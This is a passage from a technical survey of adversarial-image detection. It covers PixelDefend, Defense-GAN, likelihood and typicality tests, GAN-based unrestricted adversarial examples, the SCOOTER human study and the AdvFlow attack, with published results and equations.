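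The search in the second step is far too slow to run on real images, so the result does not give a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. He argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and the construction needs no extra training data. A detector whose claimed results imply a classifier far better than any known one is therefore suspect. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied such a classifier. The results of Ma and colleagues on MNIST imply a classifier with at least 99% accuracy under attack, while the best known classifier had 72%. For Lee and colleagues on CIFAR-10 the figures are 81% and 59%, and for Feinman and colleagues 43% and 36%.

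Tramèr treats results against a few fixed attacks as claims about every attack within the same distance, though some of the original papers claimed less. He cites the lack of adaptive attacks as a main reason for the implausible figures. When detectors and classifiers both have mathematical guarantees, their results are close. A certified detector for CIFAR-10 achieved 37% at a distance of 8/255, and a certified classifier achieved 39% at half that distance.

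The theorem doesn't apply to an image synthesised from scratch, because there is no original photograph from which to measure a distance. It can apply to some images edited through a generator. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the distance between two latent codes of a normalizing flow, so the theorem would cover an edit that shifts an image's code by a bounded amount. But Tramèr's comparisons all use distances between pixels, so they don't show which detectors would look implausible for such edits.

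Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a more hopeful result for inputs with no bound. Their classifier may decline to answer, and it sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before answering any. They guarantee few errors on the test inputs and few refusals on clean data, even if an attacker with full knowledge of the system chose every test input. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that when test inputs are arbitrary, the classifier needs both the option to decline and access to the unlabelled inputs. A classifier that must always answer has to guess about regions that its training data never covered, and without the unlabelled inputs, learning is impossible even for a rule as simple as an interval on a line.

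The guarantee is consistent with the selection argument, since refusing every image in $W$ would defeat the attack while refusing only a share $e$ of clean images. It applies to families of classifiers with a bounded VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family can produce. Large neural networks can produce so many labellings that this type of guarantee is usually weak for them at realistic batch sizes.

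## Checking an image against a generator trained on clean data

Defenders can also train a generative model on clean data and check how well each incoming image fits it, either by computing the image's probability under the model or by looking for the closest image the model can produce. The early defences of this kind, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used the generators of 2017 and 2018. Newer detectors such as EPS-AD use diffusion models.

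### PixelDefend: scoring an image by its probability

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed that adversarial images lie mostly where the distribution of training images has low probability. To estimate that probability they trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts an image one colour value at a time, row by row, from the values that come before. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

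$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the product is minuscule for any photograph and means little by itself. Song and colleagues therefore rank it against the training images. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more probable than the new image, then

$$p\text{-value}=\frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable under the PixelCNN than a new photograph, the photograph's p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01. A detector that flags every image with a p-value at or below this has a false positive rate of about 1%, as long as the PixelCNN fits new clean images as well as it fits its training images. It seems to here, because the p-values of the CIFAR-10 test images were almost evenly spread between 0 and 1.

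Song and colleagues then attacked a classifier with changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 256. The test detected FGSM and BIM attacks especially well. DeepFool and C&W usually make smaller changes, but the p-values of the images they produced still differed clearly from those of clean images. The paper shows the results as histograms and ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

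Random noise of the same size also lowered the p-values, although the classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92% of the clean ones. A low p-value, like a large MMD, therefore shows that an image has changed but doesn't identify the cause.

PixelDefend can also "purify" an image before classification. It goes through the colour values in order and replaces each with the most probable one within 16 levels of the original. Under the strongest attack tested at 8 levels, this raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 0% to 46%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. Purification combined with a classifier trained on FGSM images did best, reaching 70% under attack. After purification, the p-values of DeepFool and C&W images were barely distinguishable from those of clean images. A small further change can therefore give an altered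 image an ordinary p-value, though in these tests it usually restored the correct label too.

Song and colleagues expected the whole system to be difficult to attack. They tried an attack that followed gradients back through the purification, but the gradients vanished. Making 100 images took about ten hours, and the images failed to fool the system. They also argued that because the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, a change that makes an image more probable is unlikely to cause a mistake. They promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

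### Defense-GAN: rebuilding the image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on clean images and look for the latent code whose output is closest to the input $x$:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

The search starts from several random codes, improves each by gradient descent, and keeps the best one, $z^*$. Most of the experiments used 10 starting codes and 200 steps. The classifier then receives the reconstruction $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. For example, if $x$ is a handwritten seven with a faint pattern added, the closest digit the GAN can generate should be a seven without the pattern. The remaining difference, $\|G(z^*)-x\|_2^2$, also serves as a detection score, and a value above a threshold counts as evidence of an attack.

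Samangouei and colleagues tested this detector against FGSM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. It worked well when the search was thorough, but it could not catch attacks with very small perturbations at a low false positive rate. After too many search steps, the reconstruction also starts to include some of the adversarial pattern, and the classifier's accuracy falls.

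Defense-GAN appeared to restore correct labels very well. Under white-box attacks, four MNIST classifiers were 92% to 99% accurate with Defense-GAN, compared with 2% to 33% without it.

The reconstruction error measures how far an image is from the closest image the generator can produce. This error is small if the attacker's image came from a similar generator. Bauer and Bindschaedler point out in their survey that adversarial images from generative models may defeat this type of defence because they don't depend on an explicit perturbation.

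### How the two defences fared in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference, including these two. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which prevent an attacker from finding adversarial images by following the gradient but do not eliminate those images.

They also list symptoms of the problem, such as black-box attacks doing more damage than white-box attacks. That should be impossible if the white-box attacks are any good, since an attacker with full knowledge can always ignore some of it. Defense-GAN's published results have this symptom. FGSM with a limit of 0.3 per pixel left one MNIST classifier with 98.8% accuracy when the attacker had full access, but with 91% or 93% when the attacker worked from a substitute network.

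Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend without differentiating through its purification step. Because purification barely changes an image, they estimated the gradient as if it changed nothing. With each colour value allowed to change by at most 8/256, the attack reduced accuracy to 9%. The same classifier without the defence scored 95% on clean images. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier trained on perturbed images made it no more robust than that training alone.

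Defense-GAN did better in practice than in principle. Athalye and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST and searched its latent codes for an image near a given test digit $x$ that the classifier would mislabel, by minimising

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier is wrong and $c$ sets the balance. The search succeeded every time. The images were on average only 1.46 times as far from the originals as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. Because each one is an output of the generator, a perfect search for the closest output would return it unchanged. The reconstruction would then remove nothing, and the reconstruction error would be zero. These are on-manifold errors, at least if the generator's outputs define the manifold.

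Defense-GAN's search is imperfect, however. It returned slightly different images, and the attack failed. A second attack, which used the same approximation as the one on PixelDefend, reduced accuracy to 55%. The distance limit was 0.0051, which is a Euclidean distance of about 4 divided by the image's 784 pixels. Spread evenly over the image, that would be a change of 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The remaining accuracy was due more to the search's errors than to the idea behind the defence, so a better search might have weakened the defence.

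These experiments measured the classifier's accuracy after purification or reconstruction. They did not test the p-value or the reconstruction error as a detector. LID was the only detector among the nine defenses, and Athalye and colleagues tested it directly. They made images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, without trying to evade LID. LID accepted 97% of these images and 98% of clean ones, so it was close to guessing, even though Ma and colleagues' own attack had failed to evade it.

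### The latent-space attack and the retraining reply

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues broke Defense-GAN almost completely in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017, later revised to answer the 2018 result). Their attack also looks for a generator output close to a test digit, but requires the image to fool the classifier on average after random noise is added. The noise stands in for the small errors in Defense-GAN's search. With the same limit of 0.0051 and the settings Athalye and colleagues had used, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to 3%. With its original settings, it fell to 5%.

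In both cases the attacker edits a digit through a generator. The figures are accuracies, not detection rates, but they suggest that the detector would perform poorly too. The generator can produce the attack image exactly, but it can usually only approximate a clean digit. If the search for the closest generated image works well, the reconstruction error should be *lower* for the attack than for clean data, and the detector's AUROC would fall below 0.5. An attacker with a different generator would lose some of this advantage.

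Jalal and colleagues also explain why a rule that rejects images far from the generator's outputs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that the defence accepts only images within $\eta$ of an output, and that an attacker moves a clean image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ to get $x'$. If the defence accepts both, there are outputs $G(z)$ and $G(z')$ within $\eta$ of each. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|G(z)-G(z')\|\le \eta+\varepsilon+\eta=2\eta+\varepsilon$$

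If the attack works, these two generated images are close together but the classifier labels them differently. A defender can search for such pairs and train the classifier until they are rare. Searching over latent codes is easier than searching over pixels because a latent code has far fewer numbers than an image. The training also needs no labelled data, since it only penalises the classifier for classifying the two images differently.

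For MNIST they began with a classifier trained on PGD images, found a batch of 50 pairs, adjusted the classifier slightly, resumed the PGD training, and repeated this about ten times. They compared the result with ordinary PGD training and with TRADES, another method of training robust classifiers. These are the accuracies under a PGD attack of 40 steps on the original test digits:

| Training | Distance limit 1.5 | Distance limit 2.5 |
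|---|---|---|
| On PGD images | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| PGD images and generated pairs | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The last row needs some caution. All three classifiers had trained for a limit of 1.5, yet the new one lost only about one percentage point when the limit rose to 2.5. According to Athalye and colleagues, another symptom of obfuscated gradients is that a much larger limit hardly helps the attacker. The classifier may really be that robust, but a PGD attack alone can't establish that.

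The method also depends on the generator's quality. A poor generator requires a large $\eta$, which forces the classifier to give the same output for quite different images. With too many generated pairs, the classifier can overfit to the generator's flaws and do no better than guessing on real digits.

A gender classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of valid pairs of celebrity portraits before training and 22% after. Many of these portraits had features of both sexes, so some disagreements were about faces with no clear correct label. Before training, none of the pairs fooled the complete system, which included an imperfect reconstruction step.

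### Why high likelihood does not mean clean

A test based on an image's probability under a generator can fail even without an attacker. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a more probable image.

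| Glow trained on | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The model was trained only on animals and vehicles, but it gave house numbers a higher likelihood. A difference of about 1.1 bits in each of 3,072 colour values makes its density for a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times as high as for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Images of a single uniform colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per colour value (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

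The same thing happened with a PixelCNN, the type of model PixelDefend uses. The model would assign an image of a house number a higher probability than most of the training photographs, so the image would get a p-value near 1 and pass. Song and colleagues had noticed that their model is much better at detecting changes that make an image less probable than changes that make it more probable.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let the model treat every coordinate as an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, and give it data with the same mean but variance $v$. The average log-density per coordinate is

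$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi)-\tfrac{v}{2}$$

which rises as $v$ falls. Data that vary less than the training data therefore get a higher density, and data that don't vary at all get the highest. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a restricted kind of flow, using an approximation that assumes equal means. House numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less in all three colour channels, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. As the explanation predicts, fading photographs towards grey raised their likelihood.

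### Typicality tests and their blind spot

A follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019), proposed flagging images with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. As with the thin shell of latent codes, a model need not produce the images to which it assigns the highest density. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow never produced anything like a house number, even though it gave images of house numbers high likelihoods.

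For a batch of $M$ images, which may be a single image, the test computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-H\right|$$

Here $H$ is the model's entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over its own samples. In practice, using the average over the training images instead worked better. To set the threshold, the defender draws many batches of $M$ images from clean data that the model did not train on and measures how large $\hat\epsilon$ usually is. In the CIFAR-10 figures above, test images are 0.08 bits per dimension from the training average and house numbers are 1.0 bits away, so the gap that a two-sided test relies on is large.

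The test detected the foreign images in several cases where plain likelihood had failed. But for the same two collections of images, its success varied drastically between generative models. It also needs a model whose likelihood the defender can compute or closely approximate, which rules out GANs.

The test reduces a batch to one average, so an image with unusually high likelihood can offset one with unusually low likelihood. Two images at 2.4 and 4.4 bits per dimension average 3.4, almost exactly the value for CIFAR-10 training images, even though neither is typical. A single image can also pass the test if one feature raises its likelihood as much as another lowers it.

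Nalisnick and colleagues prove that their test, given enough images, will detect any distribution other than the model's, unless that distribution's typical set lies inside the model's. This exception matters more when the clean data is varied, because a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set. The exception also applies to an attacker who selects misclassified images from a very good generator, unless those images happen to have unusual likelihoods.

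## Images synthesised from scratch, and whether people accept them as natural

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that needs no source photograph. It searches a GAN's latent codes for images that people label correctly but a classifier doesn't. Three of the five people who developed PixelDefend also worked on this attack.

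A perturbation attack inherits its correct label from the photograph, since a small change is unlikely to turn a cat into a dog. A synthesised image has no photograph behind it, so someone has to look at it. The definition therefore relies on an oracle $o$, in practice a group of people, who can label any image in the set $\mathcal O$ of images that look realistic to them. If $f$ is the classifier, the "unrestricted adversarial examples" are

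$$\mathcal A_u=\{x\in\mathcal O : o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

The definition places no condition on where an image came from. It covers successful perturbation attacks, provided the result still looks realistic, and a newly made stop sign with an unusual font that people recognise but a car's software does not. It also covers ordinary photographs that the classifier happens to get wrong.

### The search and its three terms

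The generator $g(z,y)$ takes a latent code $z$ and a class $y$, so the attacker can ask it for a three or a seven. An auxiliary classifier $c$ trains alongside it and learns to recognise the classes. To make an image of class $y_s$ that the attacked classifier labels $y_t$, the attacker looks for the code that minimises

$$-\log f(y_t\mid g(z,y_s))\;+\;\lambda_1\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\varepsilon,\,0\}\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid g(z,y_s))$$

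The first term is small when the attacked classifier is confident in the wrong label.

The second term keeps the code near a random starting code $z^0$. Each of the code's $m$ numbers can move by up to $\varepsilon$ without penalty, and any further movement adds to the total loss. Song and colleagues included this term for variety, because without it the search might produce the same image of each class every time. The term also limits how much evidence of the search remains in the code, because small shifts hardly change the code's norm.

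The third term is small when the auxiliary classifier recognises the intended class, so the search is less likely to turn a three into an eight. The term helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues expected.

In a variant of the attack, the search also adds a small amount of noise to the pixels of the generated image.

### Results against robust classifiers

Every image the search counts as a success fools the classifier, but it may not show what the attacker intended. So Song and colleagues showed each one to five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took the majority label. Workers could also answer that the picture was not legitimate or belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority label was correct 99.6% of the time.

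The first targets were two MNIST classifiers, one trained by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues and the other by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. Both had certified defences, which guarantee that no perturbation below a given size can change the label of certain images. When each pixel can change by at most 0.1, the certificates guarantee that perturbation attacks succeed on at most 35.0% of digits for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. The attack made 1,000 images of every digit for each classifier, and workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% and 88.8% of them, respectively. Ones were much harder to make, and workers recognised only 48.3% and 57.3% of them. The certificates remain valid because they only cover perturbations.

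The next targets were classifiers trained on PGD images. This time the attacker had to obtain a particular wrong label:

| Data | Accuracy on clean images | PGD success | Success of generated images | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN house numbers | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| Celebrity portraits, by gender | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

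Any wrong label counted as success for the PGD attacks, which made their task easier, but they could make only small changes, so the columns are not directly comparable.

All of these defences try to label images correctly. Song and colleagues did not test any detectors, not even the p-value from PixelDefend. Their results give reason to suspect, but do not show, that detectors will miss such images. They end the paper more hopefully, suggesting that methods which reliably detect a shift in the input distribution could reduce the threat from both generated images and perturbations.

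The results of one experiment imply that comparing two classifiers' labels would have worked as a detector against an unprepared attacker. Song and colleagues took the images made to fool the MNIST classifier in the table, kept those that workers accepted, and gave them to other classifiers. An ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% of them correctly. The attacked classifier got them all wrong, so the two disagree on at least 92.7% of these images. On clean digits, their error rates are 1.6% and 0.7%, so they disagree on at most 2.3%. A detector that flags every disagreement would therefore have a true positive rate of at least 92.7% and a false positive rate of at most 2.3%. When the attack images included noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, the ResNet's accuracy on them fell to 73.8%, which weakens the guarantee. An attacker who knew about the ResNet could also include it in the search for attack images.

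### People as detectors

Song and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the generated digits from real ones. Workers saw a generated digit beside a random MNIST digit and had to pick the synthetic one. Other pairs, used for comparison, contained a digit altered by PGD. The limit on the change to each pixel was raised until PGD succeeded about as often as the generated images did, which required a limit of 0.31 for the first certified classifier and 0.2 for the second.

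| Classifier attacked | Workers identified PGD images | Workers identified generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wong | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits looked more natural than heavily perturbed ones, but workers still picked them out more than 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

An AUROC is the share of correct choices between a random adversarial image and a random clean one, so the workers were detectors with an AUROC of 0.768 on the first set of generated images. An AUROC that high is possible only if the total variation distance between generated and clean digits is at least 0.32. A low AUROC, however, would not have shown that the distance was small. If the workers had been right only half the time, the distance could still have been close to 1, because a computer can measure differences that people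 don't see.

### Training the generator to attack

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, changed the generator instead of searching its codes. They took a trained GAN and continued its training with an extra objective, so that it learned to produce images which fool a particular classifier. For an image $\hat x$ of class $y$, the objective is to reduce

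$$f(\hat x)_y-\max_{k\neq y}f(\hat x)_k$$

where $f(\hat x)_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$. The value is negative when some wrong class scores higher than the right one.

When Dunn and colleagues trained a GAN from scratch to produce images that were both realistic and able to fool the classifier, the changes that would make the images more realistic became almost opposite to those that would make them fool the classifier. Starting from an already trained GAN reduced this conflict a good deal. They also applied the objective of fooling the classifier at only a tenth of the training steps, because otherwise nearly all the images fooled it but looked noticeably unrealistic.

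Mechanical Turk workers judged that 80% of the images that fooled Kolter and Wong's classifier showed the intended digit. When workers had to find the generated digit among nine real ones, they missed it 50% of the time, compared with 90% for random guessing. Dunn and colleagues repeated this test with images from the original GAN that happened to fool the classifier, and workers missed 53%. Most of the visible flaws therefore came from the GAN rather than the attack.

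They also repeated the side-by-side test, and workers mistook the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% in Song and colleagues' study. A gap of about two points between studies with different workers doesn't establish that either method makes more natural digits.

The methods differ more in how well they work against a defence. Training a classifier on images from the 2018 search soon made the search ineffective. Dunn and colleagues' generator, retrained after each round, still caused new mistakes after 30 rounds, each of which added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training data. Detectors trained on known attacks might also fail against a retrained generator, but this study didn't test any detector.

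The method also worked on ImageNet with BigGAN, a much larger generator. Forty training steps were enough to fool a standard classifier more than 99% of the time when any wrong label counted as a success. When the attack targeted a particular label, the Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12. This automatic measure is high when another classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. The drop suggests that the attack moved the images far from clean data, although the score also falls if the images confuse the classifier that computes it.

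*AT-GAN* (2019) describes a similar method. It trains a GAN on clean images, copies the generator, and trains the copy to fool a classifier while keeping each output close to the original generator's output for the same code. The copy then produces an adversarial image from any random code without a search, so the code bears no trace of one.

On MNIST, the images fooled four classifiers trained on PGD images in 90.0% to 99.7% of cases, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for images from the 2018 search. The evaluation tested three forms of training on perturbed images as defences, but no detectors. The claim that the images are more realistic than those of Song and colleagues is based on a visual comparison of samples.

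*AT-GAN* also includes a proof that, under ideal conditions, the distribution of its images is very close to that of real data. The two distributions can't be close in the sense that matters for detection. An MNIST classifier with ordinary training misclassified 0.9% of clean digits and 98.7% of the attack's digits. If the attack's images show the intended digits, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.978. The copied generator's images can be close to the original's pixel by pixel and still have a very different distribution, just as a photograph altered by FGSM is close to the original and often easy to detect. A detector could use the whole of this distance, though, only if it knew which images the classifier gets wrong.

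### Logos that pass for traffic signs

An attacker can also show object-detection software an object that it will mistake for something else. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) used a GAN that generates company logos and searched its latent codes for logos that an object-recognition system would report as traffic signs. A person would see only a logo, perhaps on a van or a billboard.

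The GAN needed no further training. The search rewards codes whose logo the system takes for the chosen type of sign, and penalises codes that no longer look like random normal numbers. If the numbers in the code have mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$, the penalty is

$$\log\frac1{\hat\sigma}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2+\hat\mu^2}{2}-\frac12$$

The penalty is zero when the code's mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The squared norm of the code then equals the number of coordinates, which is its expected value for random codes, so a detector that tests the norm would not flag it. The penalty was meant to keep the logos natural, because codes far from the usual distribution give odd pictures. It controls only the mean and variance over the whole code, so a batch test could still reveal a pattern if the search pushed the same few coordinates in the same direction for many logos.

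Kotuliak and colleagues used adversarial logos made by a GAN to attack three object-recognition systems for traffic signs, and report that the logos transfer between systems and work when printed. They do not list a test against a detector among their contributions. They describe the adversarial logos as indistinguishable from the GAN's other logos. A comparison with real logos would be more relevant to a defender, because a detector could look for flaws common to all of the GAN's output.

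### SCOOTER and earlier claims of imperceptibility

Researchers have often described attacks without a limit on pixel changes as imperceptible. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence and found that many papers had measured image quality only automatically or not at all. Other researchers, including Song and colleagues, did ask people, but the reviewers judged that none of these studies gave statistically significant results.

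Their own study had 346 participants, recruited online. Each had to pass a colour-blindness test and then identify the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Each participant then rated 50 unmodified ImageNet photographs and 50 adversarial images from a single attack, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), which gave 34,600 ratings in total. Six further images were used to check that participants were paying attention.

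All of the adversarial images were edited photographs. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image, cAdv recolours parts of it with a colourisation network, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives each region colours that are common for its type of content. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA make their changes with diffusion models. Each attack started from 2,966 photographs that a classifier trained on perturbed images had labelled correctly, and edited them to try to make that classifier mislabel them.

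| Attack | Participants | Success against the classifier | Mean rating, adversarial | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

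Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether two sets of images look alike, since it requires positive evidence that the gap between them is smaller than a chosen margin. An ordinary significance test may find no difference simply because there is too little data. The margin was 0.2 points, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied between simulated groups of 50 participants. All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failure alone doesn't prove a difference, but even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. A seventh attack, designed to transfer between classifiers, also failed the test, with a gap of 1.01, and its success rate was only 3.6%.

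These results contradict the earlier claims of imperceptibility, at least under the conditions of this study. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that authors may have chosen flattering sample images, and that attacks on a robust classifier may need more visible changes. The participants also knew they were looking for edited images and had just seen examples of typical edits, so someone scrolling past the same pictures might notice less. SemAdv, a simple colour shift, had a higher mean rating than every other attack except AdvPP, so newer and more complex attacks did not always look better.

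The study also had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each picture on the same scale. If a negative rating counts as flagging the image, its false positive rate was at most 4.2%. It caught 89% to 95% of the images from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% from AdvPP.

Fazlija and colleagues excluded images synthesised from scratch because their definition compares each adversarial image with an original photograph. The experiments described above tested whether people could tell such images from real ones, but they used only handwritten digits, and the synthesised digits came from GANs from 2018 and 2019.

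### Looking natural and matching clean data

People and statistical tests respond to different features of an image. People notice a lizard of the wrong colour but not a change of one brightness level in each pixel. A test's result depends on the features it computes, whether or not people can see them.

An image can look natural and still be easy to detect. For example, a generator could make flawless portraits but save only even colour values. No one would see the difference, because changing an odd value to an even one moves it by a single level out of 256. But about half of the values in an ordinary photograph are odd, so a detector that counts odd values would catch every portrait.

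People can also suspect images that a detector passes, because clean data includes pictures that look wrong. Fazlija and colleagues had to remove ImageNet photographs with watermarks, filters, discolouration or visible noise from their study, since participants might reasonably have called them modified. If an attacker submits one of these discoloured photographs because the classifier mislabels it, a person may well suspect it. But it comes from the same collection as the clean data, so a detector has no statistical reason to flag it more often than other clean photographs of its kind. Even after the removal, real photographs had average ratings of only 0.59 to 1.03 on a scale that goes up to 2.

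The six attacks show a milder version of the same mismatch. Fazlija and colleagues measured how far each attack's images were from the real photographs using the kernel distance, a form of the MMD, computed on the features of an image network. The two attacks that people found easiest to spot, NCF (0.067) and cAdv (0.074), were much closer to the photographs than two of the diffusion attacks, ACA (0.235) and DiffAttack (0.408).

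The mismatch is only partial, since AdvPP and SemAdv did well on both the ratings and the kernel distance. When Fazlija and colleagues combined eight automatic measures, NCF ranked first and ACA last, but the number of images may have affected that ranking. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be higher for small collections, and NCF had about 2,700 successful images, compared with 241 for AdvPP.

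## AdvFlow, a search inside a model of clean images

Unlike the studies of synthesised images, which tested classifiers and people, *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) tested detectors. Dolatabadi and colleagues observed that most detectors rely on the assumption that adversarial images come from a different distribution than clean data, and they designed an attack to produce images from a similar distribution. AdvFlow edits a photograph through a normalizing flow trained only on clean images. It is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's probabilities for the images it submits.

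### Normalizing flows

In a normalizing flow, the reversible network is a function $f$ that turns a latent code $z$ into an image $x=f(z)$. The codes follow a simple distribution, in this case a standard normal one. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any image:

$$p(x)=p(z)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $z$. Stretching spreads the same probability over more room, so the density falls by that factor. For example, if $z$ has a single coordinate and $f(z)=2z+5$, every interval doubles in length, so the density of about 0.40 at $z=0$ becomes about 0.20 at $x=5$.

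For a CIFAR-10 photograph the matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, and computing its determinant is slow in general. Dolatabadi and colleagues used a form of Real NVP, a flow whose layers avoid this cost. Each layer splits its input into two halves, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and computes

$$x_1=z_1\odot e^{s_1(z_2)}+t_1(z_2),\qquad x_2=z_2\odot e^{s_2(x_1)}+t_2(x_1)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $s_1,s_2,t_1,t_2$ are ordinary neural networks. Reversing the layer is easy: $x_1$ gives $z_2$ from the second equation, and $z_2$ then gives $z_1$ from the first. The logarithm of the determinant is simply the sum of all the outputs of $s_1$ and $s_2$.

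Training adjusts these networks to maximize the average log-density of the training images, without labels or a classifier. A flow's exact inverse is useful to an attacker because it computes the code for an image in one pass. Defense-GAN had to search for a code that roughly reproduced the image.

### The attack and its comparison

AdvFlow computes the photograph's code, places a narrow normal distribution around it, and shifts the centre until the decoded images tend to fool the classifier. It chooses the shift $\mu$ to minimise

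$$J(\mu)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(z_{\text{clean}}+\mu,\;\sigma^2I)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(\mathrm{proj}(f(z))\big)\Big]$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ falls to zero when some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. The function $\mathrm{proj}$ clips every colour value to within a fixed distance (8/255 in the main experiments) of the photograph's. The search has no access to the classifier's gradient, so it tries 20 codes at a time and moves the centre towards those with a lower loss, using at most 10,000 queries. The shifted code is then decoded and clipped to give the final image.

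NATTACK, the earlier attack used for comparison, runs the same kind of search without a flow. It replaces $f$ with $\tfrac12(\tanh z+1)$, applied to each coordinate separately, so each latent number controls one colour value, whereas in AdvFlow a single latent number can affect many.

NATTACK has a 100% success rate against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and AdvFlow has 99.4%. AdvFlow needs about four times as many queries, averaging 949 compared with 238. Against three classifiers trained on perturbed images, AdvFlow does slightly better, with success rates of 40.2% to 41.2% compared with 36.9% to 39.0% for NATTACK.

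### The lemma on dependent changes

Dolatabadi and colleagues proved a lemma about how a small change in the code affects the image. If $\delta_z$ is the change in the code and $\delta$ the resulting change in the image, then

$$\delta=f(z+\delta_z)-f(z)\approx \mathcal J\,\delta_z,\qquad \mathcal J=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation of $f$. If $\delta_z$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, $\delta$ is approximately normal with covariance $\sigma^2\mathcal J\mathcal J^\top$. For NATTACK, $\mathcal J$ is diagonal, with entries $2x(1-x)$, so the changes to different colour values are independent, whereas for a flow they are usually dependent.

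Suppose two neighbouring pixels change by $2a+b$ and $2a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with variance 1. Each change has variance $4+1=5$ and their covariance is $4-1=3$, so their correlation is 0.6. This correlation could matter to a detector because neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to be alike. Correlated changes can look like a soft shadow, while independent changes look like speckle.

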